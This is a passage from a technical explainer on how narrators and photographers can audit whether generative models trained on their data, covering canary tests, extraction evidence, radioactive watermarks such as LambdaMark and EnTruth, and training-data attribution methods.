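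An owner can also build evidence from many small random choices. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024), the owner makes two slightly different versions of each item, publishes one at random and keeps the other. If the developer used neither, the published version should score higher about half the time. With 100 recordings, this would happen 63 or more times by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The owner can check the items one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without exceeding her chosen false positive rate. *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang et al., 2025) extends the approach to single images.

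These methods can also find real members. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2026) describes inserting invisible characters into documents and comparing them with similar unpublished marks. The test detected 96.7% of the marks used in fine-tuning, with no false positives in the experiments. Marking audio and photographs is harder because the marks must survive compression and editing.

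None of this helps with recordings that are already public. Shen Anyu can add a random code to his next film commentary, but not to the thousands he has already released.

### Recovering an original from the model

For older recordings and photographs, the most convincing evidence is often a copy. If a model reproduces a long or detailed original that nobody supplied to it, training on that original or a copy of it is usually the only plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula for the chance that it happened by accident:

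false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible outputs

Suppose a caption such as "Jane Smith at a conference" could lead to a billion clearly different pictures, once pose, clothes, background and lighting vary. If an auditor tries 1,000 prompts and one produces Smith's actual photograph, the chance of that happening by coincidence is around one in a million. This estimate assumes that all the pictures are equally likely, and nobody can count them exactly, but it explains why a long passage is stronger evidence than a short one and why a prompt should reveal as little of the original as possible. If a model generates several pictures for each prompt, the auditor should count each picture as a separate attempt.

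In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues recovered photographs of named people from Stable Diffusion. They generated a very large number of pictures from training captions, filtered them automatically for likely copies, and then checked those copies. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times showed that ChatGPT could continue one of its articles word for word. Zhang and colleagues report that the main studies of extraction from language models found no false positives.

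The copy has to include details that the model could have learned only from the original. A new picture with Smith's face suggests that the developer trained on photographs of her, but doesn't identify any of them. If the picture also has the same creased jacket, half-hidden exit sign and stranger at the edge of the frame, it points to one photograph. Many websites may have carried that photograph, so even a perfect copy doesn't show which site the developer took it from.

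Extraction is harder to demonstrate with a voice generator that accepts reference clips. Cai and colleagues' test gives the model the recording it is supposed to reproduce, so a close copy may come straight from the clip. A fairer test would supply the text of the suspected recording with a different clip of the narrator, or no clip. If the output had the suspected recording's cough after the same word and its page turn two seconds later, coincidence would be unlikely. A matching voice alone would not be enough, because the clip could supply that too.

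### What a negative result means

A test that finds nothing may have had little chance of finding anything. How much a miss should change someone's mind depends on how often the test misses real members:

odds after a miss = odds before it × (1 − true positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose a narrator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company used her recordings. If a test finds 85% of members at a 1% false positive rate, a negative result lowers this chance to 13%. If the test finds only 28% of members at that rate, a negative result lowers it to 42%. The best recent test on the pretraining data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 found 10% of members at a 5% false positive rate. With a test of that accuracy, a negative result would lower the chance only to 49%.

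She usually can't tell which of these calculations applies to her. To know how often a test misses people like her, she would need models trained on her recordings, which are as hard to get as models trained without them. The company may also have stopped training early or added noise to hide individual contributions.

Random canaries can also miss data that was used in training, because their guarantee covers only false positives. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reports that, in one test, Huang and colleagues' method detected every case when 1% of the training data was marked, but only 20% of cases when 0.1% was. One narrator's share of a large speech corpus could be far smaller than 0.1%.

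Dubiński and colleagues call a result that isn't statistically significant "inconclusive", but their procedure then treats the model as if it hadn't trained on the pictures. A court might reasonably do the same, since the accuser bears the burden of proof, but that gives the narrator no reason to believe that her recordings weren't used. To show that they weren't, the company would have to open its training records and let someone check that the records were complete.

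## Marking recordings and photographs before they are trained on

A spoken code at the end of an audiobook is easy to hear, so anyone preparing the recordings for training could cut it out. A data mark serves the same purpose, but listeners and viewers aren't supposed to notice it. Before releasing a recording, the narrator runs it through a program that alters the sound slightly to encode a secret message, usually a string of bits. If a developer trains on enough marked recordings, the model may learn the alteration along with her voice and reproduce it in new speech. She can then use a detector to check the model's output for the message.

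The voice tests described earlier require someone to give the model a reference clip. A detector for a mark needs only a sample of the model's output, such as a phone recording of a station announcement. If the narrator drew her message at random, the rank test also has a known false positive rate. Protective noise, such as the changes the Glaze tool makes to artworks, is meant to prevent imitation rather than trace it.

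### Why most watermarks don't survive training

Models rarely learn from raw sound. ZONOS3-Mini's codec, or tokeniser, keeps only 1,800 bits per second of speech, compared with about 706,000 for one channel of CD-quality sound. Developers design these codecs to keep what listeners can hear, so much of an ordinary watermark, which is inaudible, disappears before training starts. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also compress each photograph with an encoder, and training then adds noise, which can cover whatever remains of a faint mark.

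*Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss with AudioSeal, a watermark that speech generators normally add to their output. After marked music had passed through the tokeniser of MusicGen, a music generator, AudioSeal's detector was right only 57% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of MusicGen on unmarked clips and another on a set in which half the clips were marked. The detector couldn't tell the two models' outputs apart (AUC 0.49).

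Applying the mark repeatedly made it stronger. The AUC was only 0.51 after ten applications but rose to 0.60 after 25 and 0.71 after 50. After 50 applications, quality-rating software scored the marked music between "poor" and "bad", too low for release.

AudioSeal also has the disadvantage of generating a different signal for each recording, since a model can learn a mark more easily if it is the same everywhere. The simplest such mark is a steady tone. When Epple and colleagues added a 440-hertz tone to half the clips, the AUC was 0.78, but listeners would hear the tone. A 10-hertz tone, which is below the range of human hearing, still gave an AUC of 0.71, but routine audio processing often discards such low frequencies.

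### Radioactive text

A mark is radioactive if it survives training and someone can detect it in the outputs of the model trained on it. Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for photographs that leave a trace in image classifiers trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems that generate text.

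Sander and colleagues used a language model with a watermark that makes it slightly favour certain words, depending on a secret key and the words just before. A second model trained on its text picks up some of these preferences. The usual watermark detector found little trace of them in the second model's writing, because most of the word sequences there had never occurred in the marked text. The researchers therefore scored only sequences that had probably occurred in it, and counted each one once. Counting repeats had produced very strong false evidence that models had trained on marked text when they had not.

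With access to the second model's weights, the test gave p-values below 0.00001 when 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked. With access only to the model's outputs, and without knowing which marked texts the developer had used, the test needed about 10%. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights left a weaker but still clear trace. All of these experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show whether marked text in a pretraining corpus would also leave a detectable trace.

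The watermark also depends on a generator selecting words as it writes. A narrator recording somebody else's book can't change the words, so they have to mark the recording by altering the sound.

### Timbre watermarking and hidden echoes

*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark designed around the way developers prepare speech for training. The watermark alters the recording's spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. It adds the same ten-bit pattern at every moment, so a detector can average over time wherever in the recording a clip begins.

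While training the networks that add and read the mark, the researchers put marked speech through typical preparation steps. They evened out the volume, reduced the frequency detail and rebuilt the sound from what was left. On two of the three text-to-speech models they tested, the detector recovered at least 99.8% of the mark's bits, compared with 61–69% when the researchers left these steps out of the training. On the third, it recovered all of them either way.

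They also tried two publicly available voice-cloning tools, giving each ten short marked clips per speaker. The detector recovered all of the mark's bits from clones of 12 speakers made with PaddleSpeech, and 90–95% of the bits from clones of six speakers made with Voice-Cloning-App.

These results depend on the developer using mostly marked recordings. When 75% of a speaker's training recordings carried the mark, the detector recovered 96% of the bits, but with 25% it recovered only 66%. Liu and colleagues still consider the lower figure useful, and it is above the 48–57% they measured on models trained without the mark. But recovering 66% of the bits would be weak evidence in a dispute, because with a random ten-bit message, at least seven bits match by chance 17% of the time. Even a perfect match happens by chance once in 1,024 tries.

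Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, used a much simpler mark, a single faint echo:

marked sound at sample n = original at n + 0.4 × original at (n − 75)

At 44,100 samples per second, a delay of 75 samples is 1.7 milliseconds, too short for most people to hear as an echo. The detector applies a mathematical transform that turns a constant delay into a peak, then checks whether the peak is at the position expected for that delay.

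Tralie and colleagues trained three types of model on drums, guitar or singing, with the same echo in every recording. These models convert one sound into the style of another, such as a voice into a guitar. All three types reproduced the echo in their outputs. The echo was clearest in the simplest model and faintest in the most complex, and it was fainter still when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The echo delays ranged from 50 to 100 samples, which allows only 51 choices, so the rank test could never give a false positive rate below about 2%.

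### LambdaMark

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, put the mark into a summary of the sound instead of the sound itself. A network called Dasheng converts each twenty-fifth of a second into 768 numbers, which describe such things as the speech sounds, intonation and tone of voice. A small second network turns a 32-bit message into a direction in this 768-dimensional space, and the program shifts every frame slightly that way:

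marked frame = original frame + α × L × d

Here d is the direction, a vector of length 1, and L is the average length of the recording's frames. The number α sets the strength of the mark and is capped to protect the sound quality. A third network, SemanticVocoder, then turns the marked frames back into sound.

To check a suspicious recording, the detector runs it through Dasheng and averages the frames. Averaging partly cancels out the differences between words but preserves the shift, which is the same in every frame. The detector then decides whether the mark is present and reads the 32 bits. Li and colleagues call the mark semantic because it changes features that a voice generator has to learn anyway, which should make it harder to lose in training.

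A disadvantage is that the published recording is a resynthesis of the original performance. Software rated it at least as natural as recordings with competing marks, but less similar to the original. Speech recognition transcripts had 95% word similarity to the original text, compared with 98% for AudioSeal. Voice actors might want to hear the result before marking their whole catalogue.

#### Results on three generators

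Li and colleagues fine-tuned three generators on 2,500 marked recordings, then looked for the mark in 100 outputs from each. The generators were YourTTS, a text-to-speech model; AudioLDM2, which generates sound by diffusion from a written description; and SemanticVocoder, the network LambdaMark uses to produce marked recordings. They compared LambdaMark with AudioMarkNet, a 2025 mark for cloned speech whose developers built it for 11 speakers in the VCTK collection and tested it only on YourTTS. The table shows the share of outputs in which the detector found each mark.

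| Generator | Weights trained | AudioMarkNet, VCTK | LambdaMark, VCTK | LambdaMark, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | All | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| SemanticVocoder | All | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SemanticVocoder | Adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AudioLDM2 | Main network | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| AudioLDM2 | Adapter | 0% | 83% | 69% |

AudioMarkNet worked perfectly in the one setting it was designed for and failed in all the others. LambdaMark worked in every setting, including on VCTK, although it was trained only on LibriSpeech.

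The perfect scores on SemanticVocoder are the least surprising, because the same network made the marked recordings. The other two generators are a fairer test. Neither detector wrongly flagged any output from the clean models, but with about 100 clean outputs per setting, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. Li and colleagues probably didn't fine-tune the clean models at all. If so, the clean models differed from the others in more than the mark, and fine-tuning them on the same recordings without the mark would have been a better control.

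The recovered messages make another explanation less likely. The detector recovered an average of 81% of the bits, or about 26 out of 32, from the fully fine-tuned AudioLDM2 on VCTK. A randomly drawn message would match that well about once in 3,700 tries.

#### Fewer recordings and a smaller share

With only 100 marked recordings, the detector still found the mark in 99% of YourTTS outputs and all SemanticVocoder outputs. For AudioLDM2, it found the mark in 59% of outputs with 100 recordings and 96% with 500. These results show that a small number of marked recordings can be enough, which is encouraging for a narrator with a modest catalogue. However, every recording in these fine-tuning sets was marked. Timbre watermarking worked far less well when most of the recordings were unmarked, and the same might be true of LambdaMark.

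It also transferred less well to Spark-TTS, a text-to-speech model that represents speech as a sequence of discrete codes. Even with a stronger mark, which can harm sound quality, the detector recovered only 74% of the bits. That is still better than chance, which would match 24 or more of the 32 bits only about 0.35% of the time. ZONOS3-Mini and CosyVoice2 also use discrete codes, so the Spark-TTS result may be a better guide to current voice generators than the near-perfect results in the table.

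### Marks for photographs

A mark added to photographs can cause a model trained on them to reproduce the mark in every picture it generates. In *DIAGNOSIS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) warped pictures very slightly and unevenly. They trained a classifier to recognise this warp, generated 50 pictures with the suspected model and counted how many had it. In the standard set-up, they treated a share above about 13% as evidence that the model had been trained on the marked pictures.

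Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion with an adapter was enough to make it reproduce the warp. Models trained on warped pictures produced the warp in 91% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the others. In nine settings, including two with CelebA's photographs of faces, the test classified all 40 models correctly. When the researchers trained all of another image generator, VQ Diffusion, on pictures of birds, the figures were 96% and 6%.

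The habit faded quickly as the share of warped pictures fell:

| Share of training pictures with the warp | Share of outputs with the warp |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 2% |

In this experiment, the test would barely detect training at 20% and would miss it at 10%. Wang and colleagues got much better results by also putting a made-up word, "tq", in the captions of the warped pictures. Even when only 2% of the pictures had the warp, it appeared in 92% of the outputs for prompts that included the word. But this works only if the developer keeps the original captions, and many developers replace them with ones written by a program.

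Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *EnTruth*, added new pictures to a collection instead of altering the existing ones. They generated a distinctive frame, such as a particular billboard, and made about 100 copies of it, each filled with a different picture of a similar subject. A model that trains on these learns to draw the same frame whenever a prompt includes a secret word. If the developer has replaced the captions that contained the word, the owner can prompt for the subject instead. If the billboards all showed fruit, for example, a request for fruit at a market should produce the billboard.

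Ren and colleagues compared EnTruth and DIAGNOSIS after fine-tuning all of Stable Diffusion's main network on three collections. They judged each model from a single picture and reported F1. This score equals 1 if a test catches every marked model and flags no clean ones, and falls with either kind of error. EnTruth scored at least 0.99 with 0.5% of each collection marked, while DIAGNOSIS scored between 0.59 and 0.98 with 20% marked. A single picture is a harder test for DIAGNOSIS than the 50 that Wang and colleagues used. EnTruth scored 1 when Ren and colleagues trained only an adapter, and when they marked 0.2% of a collection of 20,000 pictures.

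EnTruth suits a picture agency better than someone who posts photographs of herself. The billboard pictures it relies on don't show her, so a developer who collected only pictures of her face would leave them out.

In 2025, Jan Dubiński and three colleagues found that existing hidden watermarks for diffusion models weren't radioactive, meaning they didn't survive the training of a new model on marked pictures. They attributed this to the image encoder and the added noise. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) showed that neither always prevents a watermark from surviving. Infinity is an image generator that builds each picture from a long sequence of bits, and BitMark makes the short bit patterns on a secret list slightly more common. These patterns make up about 50% of the total in an ordinary picture and 58% in a marked one.

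BitMark adds a mark to pictures as the image generator Infinity produces them, so a person can't use it on her existing photographs. Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 1,000 pictures marked with BitMark, then detected the mark in 98.9% of the fine-tuned model's outputs at a 1% false positive rate. They think the mark survives because it alters both the broad shapes and the fine detail of a picture. Designers of marks for photographs could try the same approach.

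### Other ways a mark can reach an output

A mark in a model's output doesn't always mean that the model trained on marked data. When Epple and colleagues had MusicGen continue the opening of a marked clip, even the version fine-tuned on unmarked clips sometimes continued the tone used as the mark. A voice generator might copy a mark from a reference clip in the same way, so someone testing whether it trained on marked recordings should give it an unmarked clip or none at all. If the suspicious audio came from a stranger, the tester may not know whether the stranger gave the generator a marked clip.

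A mark could also pass from one model to another. If VoxCPM2 had learned a narrator's mark, Alania-2 might learn it by training on VoxCPM2's synthetic speech. Finding the mark in Alania-2's output therefore wouldn't show that its developers had taken her recordings.

### Old recordings and large corpora

Recordings that are already public can't be marked, and they dilute any marked recordings released later. If a developer took 1,000 of Shen Anyu's old film commentaries, the same dataset would need 3,000 new marked recordings to reach the 75% share at which timbre watermarking still worked well.

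One person's share of the data is far smaller in pretraining. EnTruth still worked fairly well with 0.1% of a collection marked, if the researchers generated 100 pictures per model. But 0.1% of ZONOS3-Mini's corpus is 6,100 hours. A publisher that put one mark on all its audiobooks might reach that amount. A positive result would then show that the developer had used the publisher's catalogue, but not which narrators were in the training data.

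If a model associates the mark with one narrator's voice, the share of her own recordings that carry it may matter more than her share of the whole corpus. Tralie and colleagues gave men's recordings in a singing collection one echo and women's recordings another, leaving out one man and one woman. When the trained model processed these two singers' voices, each output contained more of the matching echo. An experiment with two test singers can't establish that the same would hold for a single narrator in a large speech model, but it suggests that an auditor should look for the mark in speech that imitates the narrator rather than in the model's default voice.

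### Several marks at once

If marks became common, a developer's dataset would contain many of them. Ren and colleagues found that EnTruth still scored at least 0.98 when several owners used it with different frames. Echoes are easier to confuse with one another, and in Tralie and colleagues' most complex model, the detector sometimes mistook a delay of 75 samples for one of 76.

LambdaMark's 32 bits allow about four billion messages, so two narrators are unlikely to choose the same one. But each message shifts speech in a different direction, and a model trained on hundreds of differently marked voices might average the shifts and learn none of them well. Li and colleagues put only one message in each fine-tuning set, so they didn't test this.

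A recording may be marked twice, for instance by a narrator and then by her publisher. With timbre watermarking, a second mark from the same program replaced the first, and clones reproduced only the second. When the second mark came from a separately trained version of the program, the detector still recovered 93% of the first mark's bits. Liu and colleagues later adjusted their method so that the first mark survived in both cases.

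### Compression and editing

Developers routinely resample, compress and crop what they collect. Timbre watermarking withstands this well. Its detector recovered all the watermark's bits from clones trained on resampled or moderately compressed speech, and 90–95% of them after processing harsh enough to make the clones sound much less like the speaker.

Li and colleagues tested LambdaMark by applying 11 common changes, such as filtering and background noise, to marked recordings, and found the mark almost every time. After compression with MP3 and similar formats, they found it in 75% of LibriSpeech recordings and 99% of VCTK recordings. They still detected it in 85–99% of recordings after deliberate attempts to remove it. Marks that had already passed through a model were a little more fragile. After the common changes, they detected the mark in 93% of outputs from YourTTS and 81% from AudioLDM2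 with an adapter.

The subtle warp in DIAGNOSIS survives image processing less well than EnTruth's visible frame. When Ren and colleagues saved the training pictures as JPEGs, DIAGNOSIS had an F1 score of 0.64 and EnTruth scored 1. When they combined JPEG compression with cropping, blurring, resizing and conversion to greyscale, the scores were 0.12 and 0.96. A photographer who relied on the warp could therefore get a false negative if the developer had shrunk and recompressed her pictures before training.

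## Estimating which training recordings shaped an output

A membership test or a data mark can show that a developer trained on a narrator's recordings, but not how much those recordings affected a particular piece of synthetic speech. They might account for its whole character, or the model might have produced almost the same audio without them. Training data attribution is an attempt to measure that effect.

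### Influence as a counterfactual

The influence of a person's recordings on an output is how the output would change if the developer had left them out and done everything else the same. Researchers usually measure this by how well the model predicts the output:

influence = error on the output without her recordings − error on the output with them

A positive number means her recordings made the model more likely to produce this output, and a negative number means they made it less likely.

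The direct way to find out whether a person's recordings shaped an output is to train the model again without them and compare the results. With an image generator, both versions can start from the same random noise and prompt, so the resulting images can be compared by eye. But an outsider can't retrain the model, and a developer could rarely afford to. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* that training one diffusion model can take hundreds of days of processor time, and each person would need a separate retraining.

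Chance differences between training runs can also hide the effect of a single recording. Researchers therefore tend to remove a large group of high-scoring items, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained without a random group of the same size.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a recording without retraining:

influence of recording z on output y ≈ (1/n) × g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

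Here n is the number of training recordings. The gradient g_z lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast its error on the recording would rise if that weight increased. g_y is the same list for the output. The Hessian H is a table of how the gradient of the average training error changes as the weights change.

At the end of training, the pulls of all the recordings on the weights should balance. Removing z upsets this balance by g_z ÷ n. Multiplying this amount by H⁻¹, the inverse of H, gives how far the weights would move to restore the balance. Multiplying that movement by g_y gives the change in the error on the output.

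Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training recordings. Let g_z be (2, 1), g_y be (1, 3), and H be a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 4. Then H⁻¹g_z is (1, 0.25), and its dot product with g_y is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Dividing by the number of recordings gives 0.00175, so removing the recording would raise the error on the output by about that much.

This method is hard to apply to real models. Their training often stops before the pulls balance, and the number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, or about 10¹⁹ for a music generator with 3.3 billion weights. Methods such as TRAK and LoGra therefore compress the gradients and use a rough substitute for H. The simplest method, GradDot, leaves out H and would give 5 instead of 1.75 in the example, before dividing by n.

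### Adding up one speaker's recordings

These scores are for single recordings, so anyone interested in a person has to combine them. Suppose that a method gives these scores, in thousandths, for one output:

| Speaker | Scores of her recordings | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 3, −2, −1 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5, 3 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Speaker A ranks first by sum and last by average. The sum is the better measure here because it estimates what would happen if the developer removed all of that speaker's recordings.

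The sum of the recordings' scores can still be far from the effect of removing them together. Suppose A's two highest-scoring recordings are takes of the same script. Removing either one changes little, because the model can learn the same things from the other. Removing both might raise the error by 25, though their scores add up to only 10. A narrator with hundreds of similar recordings could have a low score on each one even if together they strongly affect the output.

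### Unlearning the output

Another approach is to make a trained model forget the output and see which training items it then predicts worse. This avoids making the model forget each training item in turn, which would take one run per item.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, describe a method of this kind called MUCS. They copy the model and continue training it on the original data, while also pushing it to predict the generated picture badly. They stop when its error on that picture is close to that of an untrained model. Then they compare the two models on every training picture:

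score = (new error − old error) ÷ (new error + old error)

A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 gives a score of 0.09, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 gives 0.02. The score is an average over 100 noise samples, with the same samples used for both models and every picture. When the researchers used different noise each time, performance fell by 19%.

To test the method, Serrà and colleagues generated 20 pictures and removed the 2% of the training data that scored highest for each one, up to 40% in total. They retrained the model from scratch, generated the 20 pictures again from the same noise, and repeated the experiment six times. The table shows average AUCs for three image collections, where AUC is the chance that an output changed more after removing the highest-scoring data than after removing data at random.

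| Method | CIFAR10 | ArtBench10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| DAS, related to influence functions | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| AbU, an earlier unlearning method | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Similarity between CLIP embeddings | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

MUCS finds pictures that, as a group, influence the output. But 2% of CIFAR10 is 1,000 pictures, so the test can't establish that one person's five photographs had any influence. The pictures were also tiny, at most 64 pixels square.

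Running such a method for every output would be slow. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) trains an embedding to reproduce the rankings of an unlearning method, so that a search takes a few seconds even for Stable Diffusion. The embedding also reproduces the unlearning method's mistakes, and the AbU results suggest that these can be serious.

### Searching for similar recordings

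The approach that takes the least compute is to embed the output and search for the training items with the most similar embeddings, without using the generative model. Most tests of this on sound use music, because it's hard to know which recordings in a large corpus shaped a generated voice.

In *TRUEMUSE*, Yu and Liu (2026) generated music whose source clips were known. They fine-tuned three music generators a total of 648 times, each time on one to six clips that shared a melody, instrument, musician or genre, and tied that shared feature to an invented word. They then generated music from prompts containing the word and searched for the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. Recall@10 is the share of the source clips that appeared in the top ten results. Picking ten clips at random would give a Recall@10 of about 0.00004.

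The best embedding network, which its developers had trained to understand music, reached 0.397. The worst, an audio codec, reached 0.129. Results also depended on the generator, from 0.487 for Stable Audio Open down to 0.140 for AudioLDM2, and on what the clips had in common:

| Source clips share | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| An instrument | 0.465 |
| A musician | 0.305 |
| A melody | 0.239 |
| A genre | 0.101 |

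Musicians are the closest case to a voice. The search found about three in ten of their clips, although each model had just trained on only three clips of one musician. When the number of clips per musician rose from three to six, recall with the embeddings Yu and Liu had adapted to the task fell from 0.352 to 0.214. If a person has hours of recordings in a dataset, it may therefore be harder to find the particular clips that shaped an output, although a search for the person instead of the clips might benefit from having more of them. The benchmark can show that the model trained on a clip the search found, but not that the clip had much effect on the output.

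### The same tracks for every output

An attribution method should give different answers for different outputs. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) checked this on 7,148 outputs from a three-stage music generator. For each method and stage, they measured how strongly the scores for one output correlated with the scores for another.

In the middle stage, the average correlation was 0.991 for TRAK and 0.997 for a method that compares the directions of gradients. Both returned nearly the same tracks whatever the model had generated. A voice company that used such a method might name the same few narrators as the source of every voice it sold. LoGra did much better, with a correlation of 0.05 in the middle stage and 0.01 in the first.

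A method that assigned scores at random would also produce a low correlation, so Han, Panahi and Tatar compared their checks with actual retraining on a smaller model that writes notes instead of sound. By their own figures, two of the four checks, including the correlation between outputs, ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did, though they say all four checks did. Even the best method, TRAK averaged over ten models, had a correlation of 0.32 with the results of retraining, where 1 would be perfect.

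*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this shared influence instead of treating it as an error. It splits each score into three parts: the recording's average score over all outputs (global), the additional score for a group of related outputs (group), and the remainder for the single output (specific).

Suppose a recording scores 3.0 and 2.6 on two outputs in one group, and 1.2 and 0.8 on two in another. Its global part is the average of all four scores, 1.9. The first group's scores average 2.8, so its group part is 0.9. Subtracting both parts from the first output's score leaves 3.0 − 1.9 − 0.9 = 0.2, the part specific to that output. Most of the 3.0 reflects the model as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about this output than it first appears.

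Across four music generators and nine versions of attribution methods, the global part made up between 1% and 65% of the variation in scores. To check that the parts were real, Han, Liu and colleagues removed the tenth of the fine-tuning data that scored highest on each part and fine-tuned again. The outputs each part was supposed to affect became less likely, but only slightly. For the specific part, each audio code in the targeted outputs became about 0.3–2.3% less likely on average, after allowing for the drop in related outputs.

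### Why similarity misleads in both directions

A recording can resemble an output without having influenced it much. Two narrators may happen to sound alike, or the dataset may contain so many similar voices that removing one makes no difference. Han, Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in music and images in which some training items that resembled the output had negative influence, meaning the model would have been more likely to produce the output without them.

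A recording can also influence an output that doesn't resemble it. A model might learn from a man's audiobook how Scottish speakers pronounce a rare vowel, then use that pronunciation in a woman's voice. A search by speaker embedding would not find his recording. In the same study, the groups of outputs that depended on the same training data did not closely match genre or simple measures of sound.

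Similarity is still useful as a first filter. On COCO, the most varied of Serrà and colleagues' image collections, it did about as well as DAS. But Han, Panahi and Tatar found that each embedding network mostly picks out the features it learned to represent, such as timbre in one case. A similarity ranking therefore depends on the choice of network as well as the training data.

### When there is no main source

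Serrà and colleagues also retrained their image generator after removing 40% of the pictures at random. When started from the same noise, the retrained model produced pictures very similar to the original model's. The remaining pictures were enough for it to learn most of what the original had learned from the removed ones.

If a synthetic voice is built from 10,000 speakers, leaving out any one of them might not audibly change it, even though the voice couldn't exist without at least some of them. Each speaker's influence would then be close to zero, but a ranking would still put someone first. Before treating that person as the source, an auditor should check that removing her recordings changes the voice more than removing a random speaker's.

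The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits a person with the average effect of adding her data to many combinations of other people's data, including small ones in which her data matters more. The shares add up to the total effect. With 10,000 interchangeable speakers, each would get a ten-thousandth of the credit. This division is fair but doesn't identify a main source.

A voice that a developer fine-tuned on one person's studio sessions is an exception to all of this. Removing those sessions would remove the voice, so that person is its main source, even if the model learned to produce speech from millions of hours of other people's recordings.

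### The missing tests on voices and faces

No published experiment seems to test whether influence scores can identify the speakers behind a synthetic voice. The term "attribution" adds to the confusion because speech researchers normally use it for identifying the system that made a recording. In one version of its test, *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) merged generators that differed only in their training data, which removed the distinction a narrator would care about. *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models* (2026) describes models with different designs that were all trained on the same woman's voice, so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by speaker.

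The closest evidence for faces comes from Lin and colleagues, who treated 50 celebrities as contributors to a face generator. Calculating exact Shapley values for all 50 would require about 10¹⁵ models, one for every combination of people. The researchers instead sampled combinations and briefly fine-tuned a smaller copy of the model on each, which took 23 minutes including generation, about a tenth as long as full retraining.

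They then used each method's scores to predict how models retrained on half of the celebrities would behave. The rank correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.26 for their method, 0.22 for a simple comparison of pixels and 0.03 for TRAK. These weak results concern the demographic diversity of all the faces a model generates, so they don't show whether one celebrity's photographs shaped one picture.

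Image researchers also have benchmarks like TrueMuse, in which they fine-tune a generator on known example pictures. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports a test of this kind with 400 generated pictures. Its method traces a single concept in a picture, instead of the whole image, back to the training data. That could suit faces, since a portrait also contains clothes and a background. Researchers could easily build a speech version of TrueMuse by fine-tuning a model on a few speakers at a time, retraining it without each one, and checking whether the attribution scores predict the change.

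### Recording which inputs a generator used

A company that runs a generator can log which reference clip a user supplied, so it doesn't have to estimate this. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a music generator, MixAudio, around such a log. It accepts no text. The user chooses a registered recording as a prompt for each instrument part, and can also supply existing music as context. The log lists the recordings used for each part and section of a track.

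A recording's presence in the log doesn't prove that it affected the result, so Kim and colleagues swapped one input at a time. When they replaced the prompt, the output's timbre similarity to the new prompt rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old prompt fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Unrelated recordings score about 0.66. Replacing the context changed the harmony but had little effect on the timbre. A voice company could run the same test by generating the same sentence from each of several speakers' clips.

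The log can miss music that the model memorised in training. This is a practical concern because a Munich court held in July 2026, in a judgment that isn't final, that the music company Suno had infringed copyright in six works that its models had memorised and reproduced. Kim and colleagues searched MixAudio's training data for matches to 994 generated parts, listened to the 171 closest cases, and confirmed 32 reproductions. In 31 of them, the match was a second copy of the prompt's own recording, so the log already listed the right owner. In the other, the match was a recording that the log didn't list. The model reproduced it in all eight attempts with the original inputs and in none without the context.

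That rate is low, but the three listeners were among the paper's own researchers and heard only the parts a search tool had flagged. MixAudio also generates no vocals, and a model that sings or speaks might reproduce its training data more often, particularly when a user supplies the exact words of a recording.

For a voice service, a log could settle many disputes about a particular output. It could name the licensed voice, the uploaded clip or, in a system like Alania-2, the adapter that the system loaded. Three things would remain open:

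- The name attached to a clip may be false. Han, Panahi and Tatar describe the case of Murphy Campbell, a folk musician who found AI covers of her performances on Spotify, made from her YouTube videos and uploaded under her name. A log might show the uploaded file without showing whose performance it was.
- An outsider has to trust that the company kept the log honestly, although a digital signature can reveal later changes.
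- The log doesn't cover pretraining. None of the speakers who taught the model to follow a clip appear in the entry for that output.

### Paying royalties from attribution scores

If influence scores were reliable, a company could use them to share its revenue with the people whose recordings it trained on. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, examine a contract of this form:

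payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attribution score × revenue

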